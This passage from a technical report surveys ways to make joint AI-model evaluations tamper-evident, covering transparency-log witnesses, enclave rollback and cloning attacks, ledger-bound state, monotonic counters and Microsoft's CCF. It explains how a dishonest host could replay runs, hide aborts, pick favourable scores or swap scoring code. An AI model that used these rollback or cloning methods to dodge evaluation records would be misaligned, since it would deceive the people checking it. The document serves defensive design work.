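Most of the available witnesses are still meant for testing. Transparency.dev, the site of Google's TrustFabric team, lists a development witness that nobody should rely on, a more stable staging witness, and a production witness that is still in preparation. IPng Networks runs testing and staging witnesses and has no launch date for its production witness. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, far more than the one request about every twelve seconds that a thousand evaluations a day, with seven events each, would make. According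 to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, users should expect bugs, and failures don't page staff.

*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a policy for production use that relies on three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. These companies all have the same parent, so the witnesses are not fully independent. If the parent could make them all collude, even requiring all three cosignatures would not help. Rudberg expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Sigsum never changes a published policy but issues a new one under a new name, so old proofs remain valid. An evaluation report could name its policy in the same way, so that later readers would know which witnesses the parties had relied on.

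Few logs require cosignatures. Sigsum's verification tool and the lookup program for Valsorda's key log both reject an entry without a quorum of cosignatures. Google's witness software has also watched the logs behind the Go programming language, the software-signing service Sigstore and Android, but this doesn't show that their users' software rejects a checkpoint without cosignatures. Browsers don't check checkpoints, so they can't require cosignatures on them. Compulsory witnessing is therefore still largely untested at the scale of the web.

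### Protecting the witness's key

If someone steals a log's key and signs a false checkpoint, readers can compare that checkpoint with the log. Misuse of a witness's key is harder to detect, because witnesses don't usually keep a history of what they have signed. One remedy is to run the witness on a dedicated device. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 such devices, called ArmoredWitness, which trusted volunteers run around the world. The devices' hardware and software designs are public, and a log records every version of their software.

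The 15 devices shouldn't count as 15 independent witnesses, because Google's TrustFabric team operates the network. Transparency.dev treats them as one unit for reputation purposes and calls for more organisations to take part. If a flaw in the shared software let a log operator control all the devices, ten of them would offer no more protection than one.

Confidential computing is easier to deploy than custom hardware. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, published in April 2025, describes a prototype by Adit Sachde that runs a witness in a protected virtual machine on Google's cloud. Google's key service holds the signing key and lets only one approved version of the witness software use it. The project publishes the access rules and their change history so that outsiders can check whether the operator has given anyone else access, though they still have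 to trust AMD and Google.

The prototype keeps its record of the last checkpoint in ordinary cloud storage, outside the virtual machine. Access rules protect the storage, but anyone who got around them could restore an old checkpoint and erase the witness's record of later entries, as in the example of the two simultaneous requests. Remote attestation would not detect this, because the software would be unchanged. Confidential ledgers, which put the log itself inside enclaves, have the same problem.

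### Signatures that resist quantum computers

The most common cosignature format uses Ed25519, a signature scheme that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. For new systems, *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends ML-DSA-44, a newer scheme with much larger signatures. IPng Networks publishes keys of both types for its witnesses.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
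| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Seven cosignatures, without timestamps | 448 bytes | 16,940 bytes |

About 17 KB per checkpoint is a lot for a website to send with every new connection, but negligible for an evaluation with a handful of checkpoints. A regulator may want to verify the record many years later, when Ed25519 may no longer be safe, so the parties have good reason to use the larger signatures from the start.

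### When each party keeps its own log

The developer and the evaluator may not want to hand even encrypted entries to an outside log. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes that an organisation keep its log private and send only checkpoints to witnesses. The document is the first version of an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the IETF that has no standing as a standard. It is dated 31 August 2026 and expires on 4 March 2027 unless Mih replaces it. It depends on a proof format that is also still a draft.

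Mih's log uses a Merkle mountain range, which keeps a row of complete trees instead of joining everything under one root. A log of seven entries has trees that hold four, two and one entries. Adding entries never changes the inside of a complete tree, so it takes little computation. Each checkpoint contains the log's size, a commitment to the row of trees, the previous checkpoint's size and commitment, and a timestamp.

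A witness must check that these previous values match the last checkpoint it accepted from that log. If they don't, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. This is stricter than the C2SP protocol, where a different old size is a routine error and the log can try again. Under Mih's rule, a witness that missed a checkpoint while offline must receive it before accepting the next one, or it will mistake an honest log for an altered one.

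Any party other than the log's operator can be a witness. The draft doesn't discuss joint evaluations, but by this definition the developer could witness the evaluator's log and vice versa. After each event, each would add an entry to its own log and countersign the other's checkpoint.

Suppose the evaluator has countersigned the developer's checkpoint for size 3, which covers the first run's abort. If the developer later deletes the abort, the evaluator will refuse to sign further checkpoints, and its own log will still contain the event. A court could then compare two records, each signed by the other party, which makes it somewhat easier to decide between conflicting trees.

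Mih requires an organisation that publishes checkpoints to declare the longest interval it will leave between them, so that people can notice a missing one. The interval also limits backdating, because an entry must be at least as old as the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it. With a one-minute interval, nobody could convincingly add an invented abort an hour after it supposedly happened. The log's size reveals the number of events, and Mih suggests that organisations could hide this number by adding dummy entries, but does not specify how.

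The draft also sets out the limits of this approach. Witnesses that see only checkpoints cannot tell whether an entry is true, or whether the operator left out an event or keeps a second log elsewhere. Entries added after the last witnessed checkpoint are no better protected than those in an ordinary private log.

If two parties witness only each other's logs, they could together deceive outside readers by writing two new logs after the evaluation, backdating the checkpoints and countersigning them. At least one witness must therefore come from outside. That witness needs only the checkpoints, so the parties can keep every entry private.

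## Rollback of enclaves and logs as the remedy, 2017 to 2025

Witnesses make it hard for an operator to rewrite an evaluation log, but they can check only what reaches the log. The entries have to come from the enclave that runs the evaluation, and the host can stop and restart that enclave at any time.

### What an enclave loses when it stops

An enclave keeps its working data in protected memory and loses it when the enclave stops, crashes or restarts. A program that needs to continue afterwards has to save its state on the host's disk. Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, supports this with a sealing key, which the processor computes from its own secret and, in the stricter of two modes, from the hash of the program. In that mode, the same program on the same chip gets the same key after every restart, while a different program or chip gets a different key.

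The host cannot read or alter state that the enclave has encrypted and authenticated, but it can copy every version and later supply an old one, which decrypts correctly because it is genuine. The enclave could keep a hash of the newest version in memory, but would lose it on restarting.

Suppose an evaluation enclave saves its state after event 0 ("plan registered"), and the host copies the file. Run 1 goes badly, so the host cuts the power, restores the copy and restarts the enclave. The restored state has no record of run 1, so the enclave begins it as if for the first time. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLBACCINE*, point out that a restarting program cannot tell this attack from an ordinary crash. Trask and colleagues' procedure avoids the problem because both parties must upload their material again after a restart. An evaluation that runs for days and saves its progress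 does not have this protection.

Rollback can also expose secrets. *Blockchain and Trusted Computing* (Brandenburger, Kapitza and colleagues, 2018) describes a sealed-bid auction in which only an enclave can decrypt the bids. A malicious host lets the enclave evaluate the auction, resets it, waits for another bid and has it evaluate again, and so learns about bids the host cannot read. An evaluator that hosts a joint evaluation could similarly learn the results of individual prompts when the developer has agreed to release only the total. If the model passes 365 of 500 prompts, then 364 of 499 after a reset with one prompt left out, it must have passed the missing prompt, provided its other answers stayed the same.

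### Rollback and cloning

A host can also obtain extra attempts without using an old state, by launching several enclaves with the same software. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) call this a forking attack when the server connects different users to different copies. A server that can run only one copy at a time can still fork the program by swapping saved states, but then every fork involves a rollback. LLD, a system built by Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), has a separate defence against each problem. It limits the number of copies by requiring enclaves to hold a lease to run, and it uses another mechanism to detect old states.

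| | Rollback | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| What the host does | Restarts an enclave from an old saved state | Starts several enclaves with the same software |
| What the host needs | A copy of the old state | The parties' secrets inside every copy |
| Effect on an evaluation | Run 1 happens, then happens again | Ten enclaves each perform run 1, and the host reports one |
| What prevents it | A way to recognise the newest state | A limit on how many enclaves receive the secrets |

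A clone on a second machine has a different sealing key and cannot open the first machine's sealed state, so it has to get the weights and prompts from the parties. If the developer's server gives the decryption key for the weights to any enclave with an approved measurement, every clone will receive it.

### Why an enclave needs outside help

In their 2017 paper, Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that no protocol can survive crashes seamlessly and also prevent rollback without extra hardware. They state this as a consequence of their model, without a formal proof. The reasoning is that after a restart, the enclave can learn about the past only from the host, and an honest host recovering from a power cut may supply the same data as a dishonest host that caused one. An enclave that resumes in the honest case will therefore also resume in the dishonest one, while an enclave that does not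 resume prevents rollback but cannot recover from real crashes.

Some party outside the host's control therefore has to record the enclave's progress. In Brandenburger and colleagues' system, Lightweight Collective Memory, the users do this. Each user stores the sequence number of their last operation and the hash-chain value that the enclave returned with it, and sends both with the next request. The enclave compares them with the values in its saved state and halts if they don't match. If the evaluator last received number 3 and the host has restored the state from after operation 1, the evaluator's next request exposes the rollback.

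This design suits colleagues using a shared database better than it suits a joint evaluation. It detects nothing until an affected user sends another request, and it assumes that the users, who all share one communication key, trust one another. A developer who is both a user and the host can restore an old state and resend its own old request. The request matches that state, so the enclave carries it out again, and the developer can decrypt the reply and read a second score.

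### Tying each step to a ledger

In *Giving State to the Stateless* (2019), Kaptchuk, Green and Miers replace the users' memory with a public ledger. Their enclave has no permanent storage and holds a single secret key, K. The ledger publishes whatever anyone sends it and returns a proof of publication. Every message between the enclave and the ledger passes through the host, which may be malicious.

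They arrive at their protocol by repairing simpler ones:

1. The enclave encrypts its state and gives it to the host. The host can replay an old state with new inputs.
2. The enclave stores the encrypted state on the ledger. The host can show it an old copy of the ledger, complete with a valid proof, and the enclave has no trusted clock to reveal that the copy is old.
3. The host must publish a commitment to its next input before the enclave computes anything. Replaying an old state now means replaying the old input too, but the program may draw different random numbers and produce a different result.
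4. The enclave also derives its random numbers from what the ledger has published, so a replay repeats them.

In the finished protocol, the ledger links the posts of one computation in a hash chain. Post number i has the hash h_i = H(data_i ‖ h_{i−1}). Step i then works as follows:

1. The host commits to the step number, the input, the saved state and the program, and posts the commitment.
2. The ledger returns the post and a proof that it is on the ledger.
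3. The enclave checks the proof, recomputes h_i and verifies that the input, state and program it received match the commitment.
4. From K and h_{i−1} it computes the key k_i, and uses this to decrypt the saved state.
5. From K and h_i it computes the next key, k_{i+1}, and the random numbers for this step.
6. It runs the program, encrypts the new state with k_{i+1} and gives the output and the new state to the host.

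The enclave computes the keys and random numbers with a pseudorandom function. The function's outputs look random to anyone without its key, K, but the same input always gives the same output.

If the host replays step 1 after seeing a bad result, the same post gives the same h_1, and therefore the same random numbers, input and output. To try a different input, the host would need another post that directly follows h_0, because only such a post leads to the key that opens the old state. But the ledger allows only one post in each position of the chain, and a new post at the end of the chain leads to the key for the newest state instead.

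The protocol can survive crashes without detecting them. If the power fails halfway through a step, the enclave repeats the step and produces the same output, and it doesn't need to detect whether the host caused the failure.

An AI evaluation may not give the same score when it is replayed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' scores still varied at temperature zero, and fixing the random numbers may not remove every other source of variation on a large computer. The host could then replay an evaluation several times and choose among slightly different scores. An evaluation enclave can make these replays visible by creating a new key pair at every launch and accepting only a start entry that names its own public key. After a restart, the old entry names the wrong key, so the enclave needs a new entry in the log. The enclave can no longer resume seamlessly, but readers of the evaluation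 can see every restart.

### New sessions and forced publication

Kaptchuk and colleagues mostly consider programs that a host may launch repeatedly. Every launch starts a new chain with its own random numbers, which is harmless for most of their applications. In their password example, a restart creates a new encryption key unrelated to the user's files, but in an evaluation, a restart would amount to a new attempt.

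Kaptchuk and colleagues also describe one-time programs, which a given enclave can start only once. The enclave computes the chain's identifier from K and the program, so launching the program again leads back to the same chain. A machine with a different K would compute a different identifier, so cloning is still possible. Copies that all hold the same K stay on one chain, and Kaptchuk and colleagues consider this arrangement for programs that move between computers. Computing the identifier from the evaluation plan alone would also put all copies on one chain.

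The protocol can also require the host to publish messages before the program continues. A program may produce a public message along with its ordinary output, and the enclave records a hash of the message in the encrypted state. The enclave will not perform the next step unless the next post contains the message. Kaptchuk and colleagues note that the enclave cannot make the host publish anything and can only stop the program from continuing.

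The method is applied to files that employees may open only if the access is recorded. The employee names a file, the enclave encrypts the name with an auditor's public key, and the employee posts the encrypted name on the ledger. The enclave decrypts the file only after the name is posted.

Releasing an evaluation score would need to be split into two steps in the same way, because the host would otherwise see the score before the log had an entry about it. In the first step, the enclave finishes the run, keeps the score in its encrypted state and produces the entry "run 2 finished" with a commitment to the score. In the second, it releases the score once it has proof that the entry is in the log. Under this commit-before-release rule, a host that stops after the first step leaves a record of a finished run with no released score, and one that stops earlier leaves a start entry with no finish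 entry.

### What the ledger must guarantee

The proof of security rests on several assumptions about the ledger:

- Nobody can change or erase a post.
- Nobody can forge a proof of publication, and anyone can check one.
- The ledger links the posts of each computation in a hash chain with no branches.
- Only the host of a computation can add posts to its chain.

Kaptchuk and colleagues tested the idea with SGX and a private copy of Bitcoin. Starting the enclave took about 1.15 seconds, and the protocol's operations took about 2 milliseconds per step. On the real Bitcoin network, each step would take about 70 minutes because the enclave waits for a block and six more after it. Logging the seven events of the example evaluation would take over eight hours, while cosignatures from witnesses would take a few seconds.

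Forging a Bitcoin proof is expensive but possible. Kaptchuk and colleagues estimated that producing seven false blocks would cost a miner 87.5 bitcoins in lost income at the time. Their security argument limits an attacker to one extra step per forged proof, because the state that results from a forgery does not fit the real chain. But if a whole evaluation run is a single step, each forged proof allows one hidden run.

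In their 2018 paper, Brandenburger and colleagues reject blockchains like Bitcoin as a way to protect enclaves against rollback. Such a network sometimes abandons its newest blocks in favour of a longer branch, which undoes transactions, so an enclave that follows it would have to accept rollbacks as part of normal operation. They conclude that an enclave should act only on final entries. Kaptchuk and colleagues' waiting period makes a reversal unlikely and costly, which may be enough for a small payment, but the parties to an evaluation have no reason to accept the remaining risk when a signed log costs less and works faster.

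Kaptchuk and colleagues suggest using Certificate Transparency, a signed log, as the ledger, provided its operator is trustworthy. An operator that colludes with the host could sign two trees with different posts directly after event 0, and the enclave would continue from the same state in both. To prevent this, the enclave itself must check that every checkpoint has enough cosignatures.

Certificate Transparency doesn't link an entry to its predecessor, so the enclave would have to read the whole log to rule out another entry between the two. An inclusion proof shows that "run 1 started" is in the log, but not that it appears only once for the same plan. This matters less for an evaluation than for a payment, because anyone who reads the log will see both starts.

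The protocol also depends on K staying secret. Kaptchuk and colleagues call a leak catastrophic and cite attacks on SGX that could cause one. They recommend that the enclave derive a separate key for each program, so that a bug in one program doesn't expose the others.

### Secrets that require a log entry

An enclave that holds a decryption key can follow the same rule. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) starts with the sealed envelope that Ryan, as a teenager, would leave his parents to say where he was going. If he came home on time, he could see that nobody had opened it. The digital version needs a trusted device, because someone who holds both a key and an encrypted file can decrypt the file without leaving a trace.

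Ryan's device stores the decryption key and the last root it accepted from a Merkle tree log. Anyone who wants to decrypt a file first enters the request in the log. They then give the device the new root, an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the old root. If both proofs are valid, the device decrypts the file and stores the new root. People who sent encrypted files can read the log to see whether anyone has opened theirs. If that reveals too much, the entries can show only how many files someone decrypted.

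Without a further check, the operator could show the device one log and the users another. Ryan considers gossip insufficient because the device cannot reliably take part in it. Instead, the device signs its stored root together with an unpredictable value, such as random numbers from the users or the day's closing price on a stock exchange. Users compare this root with their own copy of the log. If someone denies them access to the log or the device, Ryan says, they should assume that the agreement has broken down.

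The device must store the last root permanently, and an enclave would have to recover that root correctly after a restart. A host that could restore an old root could build a false branch from it, add a decryption request, obtain the file and discard the branch. Witnesses would also help here, because they would refuse to cosign the false branch.

Ryan described the design but did not build it. *Accountable Decryption made Formal* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Ryan co-wrote, later implemented a version. With 300,000 entries in the log, decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and finding a malicious decryptor took at most 69 milliseconds.

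For a joint evaluation, the key could be the one that protects the weights or the prompts. Each party's key server would send the key only to an enclave whose start entry is already in the log. Each clone would then need its own start entry, so the log would record cloning as well as rollback.

### Counting guesses and counting runs

*SafetyPin* (2020) describes encrypted phone backups that a user can recover with a short PIN. The system logs each recovery attempt, and its hardware devices prevent brute-force guessing even if some of them are compromised. Kaptchuk and colleagues had proposed a similar limit on guessing for a single cheap device, which would release the encryption key only if the PIN was correct and the step number was still below a fixed maximum.

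Both systems have to count an attempt before they check it. If a device checked the PIN first, a thief could see that a guess was wrong and cut the power before the counter was updated. Chu and colleagues describe a variant in which the program writes the new count but answers without making sure it has reached the disk. A well-timed crash then loses the count, and rollback protection doesn't help because nobody has restored an old disk. An evaluation that logged a run only when it ended would have the same flaw.

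The comparison also fails because a limit of ten attempts protects a phone well but gives an evaluation almost no protection. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 0.1% chance of success, and repeating a wrong guess is useless, whereas ten runs raised the example model's chance of passing from about 8% to more than 50%.

A crash can also do more harm in an evaluation than in PIN entry on a phone. An owner who loses one of ten guesses to a flat battery still has nine, but if an evaluation plan permits a single run, one power cut ends it, so the parties will want to allow restarts. An evaluation log also doesn't need to enforce a strict limit, because a reader who sees all ten runs can take them into account. A phone does need one, because a log can't undo a thief's access to the data after a correct guess.

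### Counters and replicas

The older defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number stored in permanent hardware that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The enclave hashes all its data into one digest, combines it with the counter's value and signs the result. When it loads saved data, it checks the signature and rejects the data if the recorded counter value differs from the current one.

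Counters have several disadvantages. An SGX processor has about 200 of them for all its enclaves, according to Kaptchuk and colleagues, and the newer TDX and SEV-SNP designs have none, according to Burke and colleagues. A counter stays with its machine, so a program can't easily move to another. If the enclave raises the counter and the machine crashes before saving the new state, the enclave will wrongly detect a rollback even though the host is honest. Repeating the interrupted operation can fix this, but only if the operation always gives the same result, which a test of an AI model may not.

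The counters are also slow. Brandenburger and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds per increment in 2017, and a database that used such a counter for every operation ran about 12 operations per second. The counter would add less than half a second to an evaluation with seven events, so speed is a problem only if the enclave logs many more events.

Other systems keep the record on several machines. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) lets enclaves on different computers store one another's counters. Its stated guarantee is that an attacker can break the protection only by resetting every participating computer. That guarantee is weak if one company owns all the computers, and much stronger if the developer, the evaluator and an outsider each run some.

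*Narrator* (2022) follows the same approach with a faster way of exchanging updates. Nimble (2023) also protects applications in general, but developers have to adapt them to a new interface and identify what needs protection. Chu and colleagues' Rollbaccine requires no such changes. It works beneath the file system and copies all of a program's disk writes to other machines. When a program requires a write to survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits for the copy to finish. It copies other writes in the background. After a rollback, it restores the missing data.

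| Defence | Where the record is | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | The same machine | 60 ms per increment |
| ROTE | Other enclaves | 1 to 2 ms per update on a fast network |
| Narrator | Five enclaves on a local network | 3 to 8 ms per update, about 6,000 updates per second |
| Nimble | A service that the application calls | 208 times slower than Rollbaccine when the program writes a lot |
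| Rollbaccine | Copies of the disk on other machines | At most 19% in most tests; 71% of throughput and 2.7 times the delay in a simulated mail server |

The figure for ROTE comes from slides by Matetic (2017), in *ROTE*. The developers of a competing system measured the figures for Nimble, on the kind of work where their own design does best. The figures in the table come from different workloads, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

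*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) shows that such systems need at least 2k + min(b, r) + 1 machines if up to k machines fail, r of them by rolling back, and up to b healthy machines may crash and recover. Tolerating one failure of any kind, including a rollback, therefore takes four machines, while three would be enough if rollbacks could not happen.

The reason resembles the quorum condition for witnesses. With three machines and one allowed to fail, a program can count on reaching only two. If it stores an event on two and later reads from two, only one machine may be in both groups, and that machine may have rolled back. With four, it writes to three and reads from three, so at least two machines are in both groups, and at most one of them has rolled back. Keshavarzi and colleagues also found that errors in some earlier recovery protocols could make them return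 wrong data. A restarted machine cannot safely recover by simply adopting the newest state the others report.

Systems in commercial use have their own defences. Chu and colleagues mention Signal's service for recovering keys and CCF, Microsoft's framework for confidential ledgers.

All these methods let an enclave continue correctly after a crash, but readers of an evaluation want to know that the crash happened. Rollbaccine, for example, is designed to make rollbacks invisible to the program. After a restart, the enclave would hold the right state, including the note that run 1 had begun, but an outsider would see none of this unless the enclave also wrote an entry in a log.

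### Restarts with permission

Most of this work treats every return to an earlier state as an attack. Burke and colleagues point out that administrators often have good reasons for one, such as a new version of a program that crashes. Their system, REBOUND, permits such rollbacks. A reference monitor, a trusted component isolated from the application, handles every change of state. An administrator must explicitly request a rollback. The monitor then checks the request against a policy, restores the old data and records the event, the person responsible and the reason in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

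The monitor then seals the restored data and the log together under a new counter value. Going back to version 3 after version 5 therefore creates a sixth state with the contents of version 3, and the history still shows versions 4 and 5. If an attacker supplies the original version 3 without permission, it fails the usual counter check.

Burke and colleagues explain why ordinary rollback protection and a log kept by the application are not enough together. The protection covers only the current data, so an attacker could show the administrator an outdated list of earlier versions and get them to restore one with a known security hole. The application could also omit, reorder or misdescribe log entries, and the layer underneath would have no way to check. The same problem would arise if an evaluation script logged its own runs while another program controlled when they started, so the component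 that starts the runs should write the entries.

In tests with software releases on the GitLab platform, REBOUND added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to complex ones. Looking up a record took under 13 milliseconds after 100 releases. An evaluation restarts far less often than these jobs run, so these costs would not matter.

A restart after an abort could follow the same pattern. The plan in event 0 would be the policy, stating how many restarts the parties allow, for what reasons and with whose approval. If run 1 ended in a power cut, both parties would sign a request to restart, and the enclave would check it against the plan before writing event 3, "run 2 started". That entry would refer to the abort in event 2 and include the reason, or a commitment to it. The host could still cut the power deliberately and blame the electricity company, but the log would record that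 explanation, who approved it and how often the parties had used it before.

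## Confidential ledgers run inside enclaves, 2019 to 2026

Witnesses check a log's operator from outside. A confidential ledger replaces the operator with a program that runs inside enclaves, so the owner of the machines cannot read the entries it encrypts or make it sign a false checkpoint. Microsoft's open-source Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is the most fully documented example. Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023) describe its design in *Confidential Consortium Framework*.

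In CCF, operators run the machines, members jointly govern the service, and users send it requests. In a joint evaluation, a cloud company could be the operator, the developer and the evaluator could be the members, and the enclave that runs the test would be a user. CCF's design allows for operators who try to read or alter the data, but not for operators who deliberately interrupt the service. A joint evaluation has to allow for both, because a host may want a run to disappear.

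### How CCF records an entry

A CCF service consists of several machines, called nodes, each with its own enclave running the same program. One node is the primary and the others are backups. Suppose the evaluation enclave wants to record event 1, "run 1 started":

1. It opens an encrypted connection that ends inside a node's enclave. A backup passes the request on to the primary.
2. The primary carries out the request on a set of tables. Changes to public tables go into the ledger in plain text. The enclave encrypts changes to private tables with a key called the ledger secret, which the nodes share.
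3. The primary appends the changes to the ledger as one entry and replies with the entry's number, such as 2.15. The 15 is the position in the ledger, and the 2 is the view, a number that goes up whenever the nodes try to elect a new primary.
4. The primary copies the entry to the backups.
5. From time to time, the primary computes the root of a Merkle tree over the whole ledger, signs it and appends the signature as an entry of its own.
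6. Once a majority of the nodes have that signature entry, it and everything before it count as committed.

The signed root serves as a checkpoint. After the commit, a user can ask for a receipt, which contains the signed root and an inclusion proof, the hashes that connect one entry to that root. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

If the primary fails, the backups elect a new one. A node votes only for a candidate whose last signature entry is at least as recent as its own, which ensures that the winner has every committed entry. The new primary discards any entries after its last signature entry. A service keeps working as long as a majority of its nodes are running, so a three-node service can survive one crash and a five-node service can survive two.

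To handle rollback, CCF never lets a crashed node resume from its disk. The machine has to rejoin as a new node with a new key and fetch the current ledger from the others, so three nodes are enough to survive one crash. Keshavarzi and colleagues showed that a system may need four if one machine can roll back, but their formula requires the fourth only if healthy machines may also crash and return with their saved state, which CCF's nodes never do.

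### A reply is not yet a record

The primary replies in step 3, before any other node has the entry. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) explains that early versions of Intel's SGX enclaves had only 128 MB of protected memory, too little to hold replies to many users while the nodes agreed. An entry is therefore pending at first, and becomes committed if a majority of nodes receives both the entry and a later signature, or invalid if the primary fails too early.

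The early reply therefore has the same weakness as a signed promise in Certificate Transparency. If the evaluation enclave used the prompts as soon as it received the number 2.15, a host that also runs the nodes could stop the primary before the entry reached the other nodes. View 3 would then begin without the entry, and the ledger would have no record of run 1. The evaluation enclave therefore has to wait for the receipt before it uses the prompts.

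*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on CCF that records every disclosure of a user's data before it happens. The system confirms a ledger entry only after it is committed, and it has CCF sign after every update instead of waiting for a batch. Confirmation took 43 milliseconds on average, a negligible wait for an evaluation with seven events.

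Reading the ledger raises a similar problem. Any node can answer a read-only request from its own copy, and a primary that the others have just replaced may not know it yet. For a short time, its answers can leave out entries the new primary has already committed. An evaluation enclave that restarts and asks whether run 1 has begun could wrongly be told no. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues consider this rare and don't plan to change it, since most applications can tolerate it. But a host that controls the network between the nodes can try to cause it. Shiina and colleagues avoid stale answers by treating each read as a write and returning the result only after the write commits.

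Treating reads as writes also lets the ledger show who looked at a private entry. It normally doesn't, because CCF does not record read-only requests. If an evaluator wants to know whether anyone opened the entry that contains a score, the application has to log each read itself.

### Votes and key shares

Someone must be able to replace a failed node or update the software, and whoever can do that could also install a program that leaks the data. CCF gives this power to the members. Their rules, which CCF calls the constitution, are a short program that lists the permitted actions and the votes each one needs. A member proposes an action, such as admitting a node or approving a new version of the code, and the others vote. By default, an action passes if more than half of the members vote for it. The ledger keeps every signed proposal and vote in public tables, so an outsider can check them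 without the ledger secret.

If the developer and the evaluator are the only members, a majority requires both, so neither could change the software alone. Either could also block the replacement of a failed node. With a third member, such as a regulator, no single member could block a replacement, but any two could approve new code against the wishes of the third. The members can write a different rule, such as one that gives the developer and the evaluator a veto over code changes but not over replacing nodes.

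If most of the nodes fail at once, the service stops, because no majority remains to commit anything. Members can restart it from a single surviving copy of the ledger:

1. An operator starts new nodes with the old ledger files, and they restore the public tables.
2. A member proposes to reopen the service. The proposal names both the old and the new service identity, meaning the public key that users rely on, and the members vote on it.
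3. The members submit their recovery shares. CCF had encrypted the ledger secret with another key and split that key into n shares, one per member at most, so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing.
4. The enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the ledger secret and restores the private tables.

This recovery can lose committed entries, because the surviving copy may be out of date. A host could cut the power to all the nodes after event 2 and offer a copy that ends at event 0. The members would notice that the service has a new identity, and a party with a receipt for event 2 could prove that the entry had existed. An outsider who learns only the new identity would see nothing wrong. The members should compare their receipts with the restored ledger before they vote, and the evaluation report should list every identity the ledger has had.

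The shares also limit the ledger's secrecy. They sit in a public table, each encrypted for one member, next to the encrypted ledger secret, so any k members with a copy of the ledger can together decrypt its private entries without an enclave. If k is 2 and the developer and the evaluator are the only members, this does no harm, since the ledger only has to protect each from the other. With a regulator as a third member and k still at 2, the developer and the regulator could together read what the evaluator had logged. If k were 1, any member could read all the private entries alone. If too many members lose their keys, nobody can recover the service.

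### Speed, and the service Microsoft sells

Howard, Alder and colleagues measured how many short messages a five-node service could store and retrieve per second, with the application written in each of two programming languages.

| Application | Writes per second | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|
| C++, in SGX enclaves | 64,800 | 881,000 |
| C++, without enclaves | 118,000 | 1.24 million |
| JavaScript, in SGX enclaves | 15,700 | 90,700 |
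| JavaScript, without enclaves | 33,700 | 219,000 |

Running inside enclaves roughly halved the write speed. In a separate test with one node and one user, a write took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, or 2.3 milliseconds when it triggered a signature. These times were measured to the early reply, not the commit, so the 43 milliseconds that Shiina and colleagues measured is a better guide for an evaluation.

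Microsoft offers Azure Confidential Ledger, a hosted, append-only ledger based on CCF. Microsoft's SQL Server database and Azure's immutable file storage store digests of their data in it so that later changes can be detected. Parties who wanted to log an evaluation there would need to find out who casts the members' votes and who holds the recovery shares, because those people control the software and can decrypt the ledger.

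### Faults in the consensus code

Enclaves protect a program from its host but not from bugs in its code. CCF's agreement protocol is based on Raft, a well-known protocol, but its developers changed it so much that the existing proofs for Raft no longer applied. Howard and colleagues describe how they checked the modified protocol in a 2024 paper.

They used TLA+, a formal language for specifying such systems, to describe every step the nodes can take. Software then searched possible sequences of steps, including crashes and lost messages, for any that broke a rule, such as that two nodes must never commit different entries at the same position. They also recorded what the real C++ code did in its tests and checked whether the specification allowed it. The search covered about 100 million states, while the ordinary tests reached around ten thousand at most. The work found six serious faults.

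| Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|
| While the group of nodes was changing, the code counted votes across the old and new groups together instead of requiring a majority in each | Two primaries in the same view |
| A new primary could commit entries from an earlier view without first adding one of its own | Entries counted as committed too early |
| A backup's rejection message could move the commit position forward | Entries counted as committed that were not |
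| Delayed rejection messages could make a backup delete part of its ledger | Loss of committed entries |
| A backup could confirm more entries than it had just received, without checking that they matched the primary's | The primary relied on copies that did not exist |
| A node leaving the group could switch off too early | The service stopped for good |

Microsoft's engineers fixed all six faults before any user was affected, though partly through luck. The faulty vote count was in software already in use, and it did no harm only because operators had always added or removed nodes one at a time. The first fix for the early-commit fault passed every test, but months later the team found that it was also unsafe.

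The fourth fault is the most worrying for an evaluation log because it could have removed the confirmed record of an abort, even without an attacker. Receipts saved by the parties would have exposed the loss. The checks lower the risk of similar faults but don't rule them out, because the software could explore only a limited number of steps. They also covered only the protocol, not the application, the members' rules or the hardware.

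### Why the enclave's software needs a log

Remote attestation would have passed every node that ran the faulty versions, because it only identifies the software a node is running. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, argues that users can't solve this problem by reviewing the code themselves. Cloud services often change every week, sometimes to fix an urgent security hole, and reviewers can miss serious flaws for years.

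A dishonest provider could exploit those frequent updates. It could send one user to an enclave running a special version that copies the user's data elsewhere, and call that version a security update. The attestation report and the provider's signature would both be valid, and nobody else would see that version. In an evaluation, the provider could use the same trick to replace the scoring code between run 1 and run 2.

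Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a Code Transparency Service, an append-only public ledger of signed statements about software. For an evaluation it would work as follows:

1. The developer of the scoring code signs a statement that contains the hash of the new version.
2. The service checks the statement against its rules, for example that an approved build system produced the file, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt.
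3. The host starts an enclave with the new version.
4. Before sending weights or prompts, each party checks the attestation report, the signed statement and the receipt, and confirms that all three refer to the same hash.

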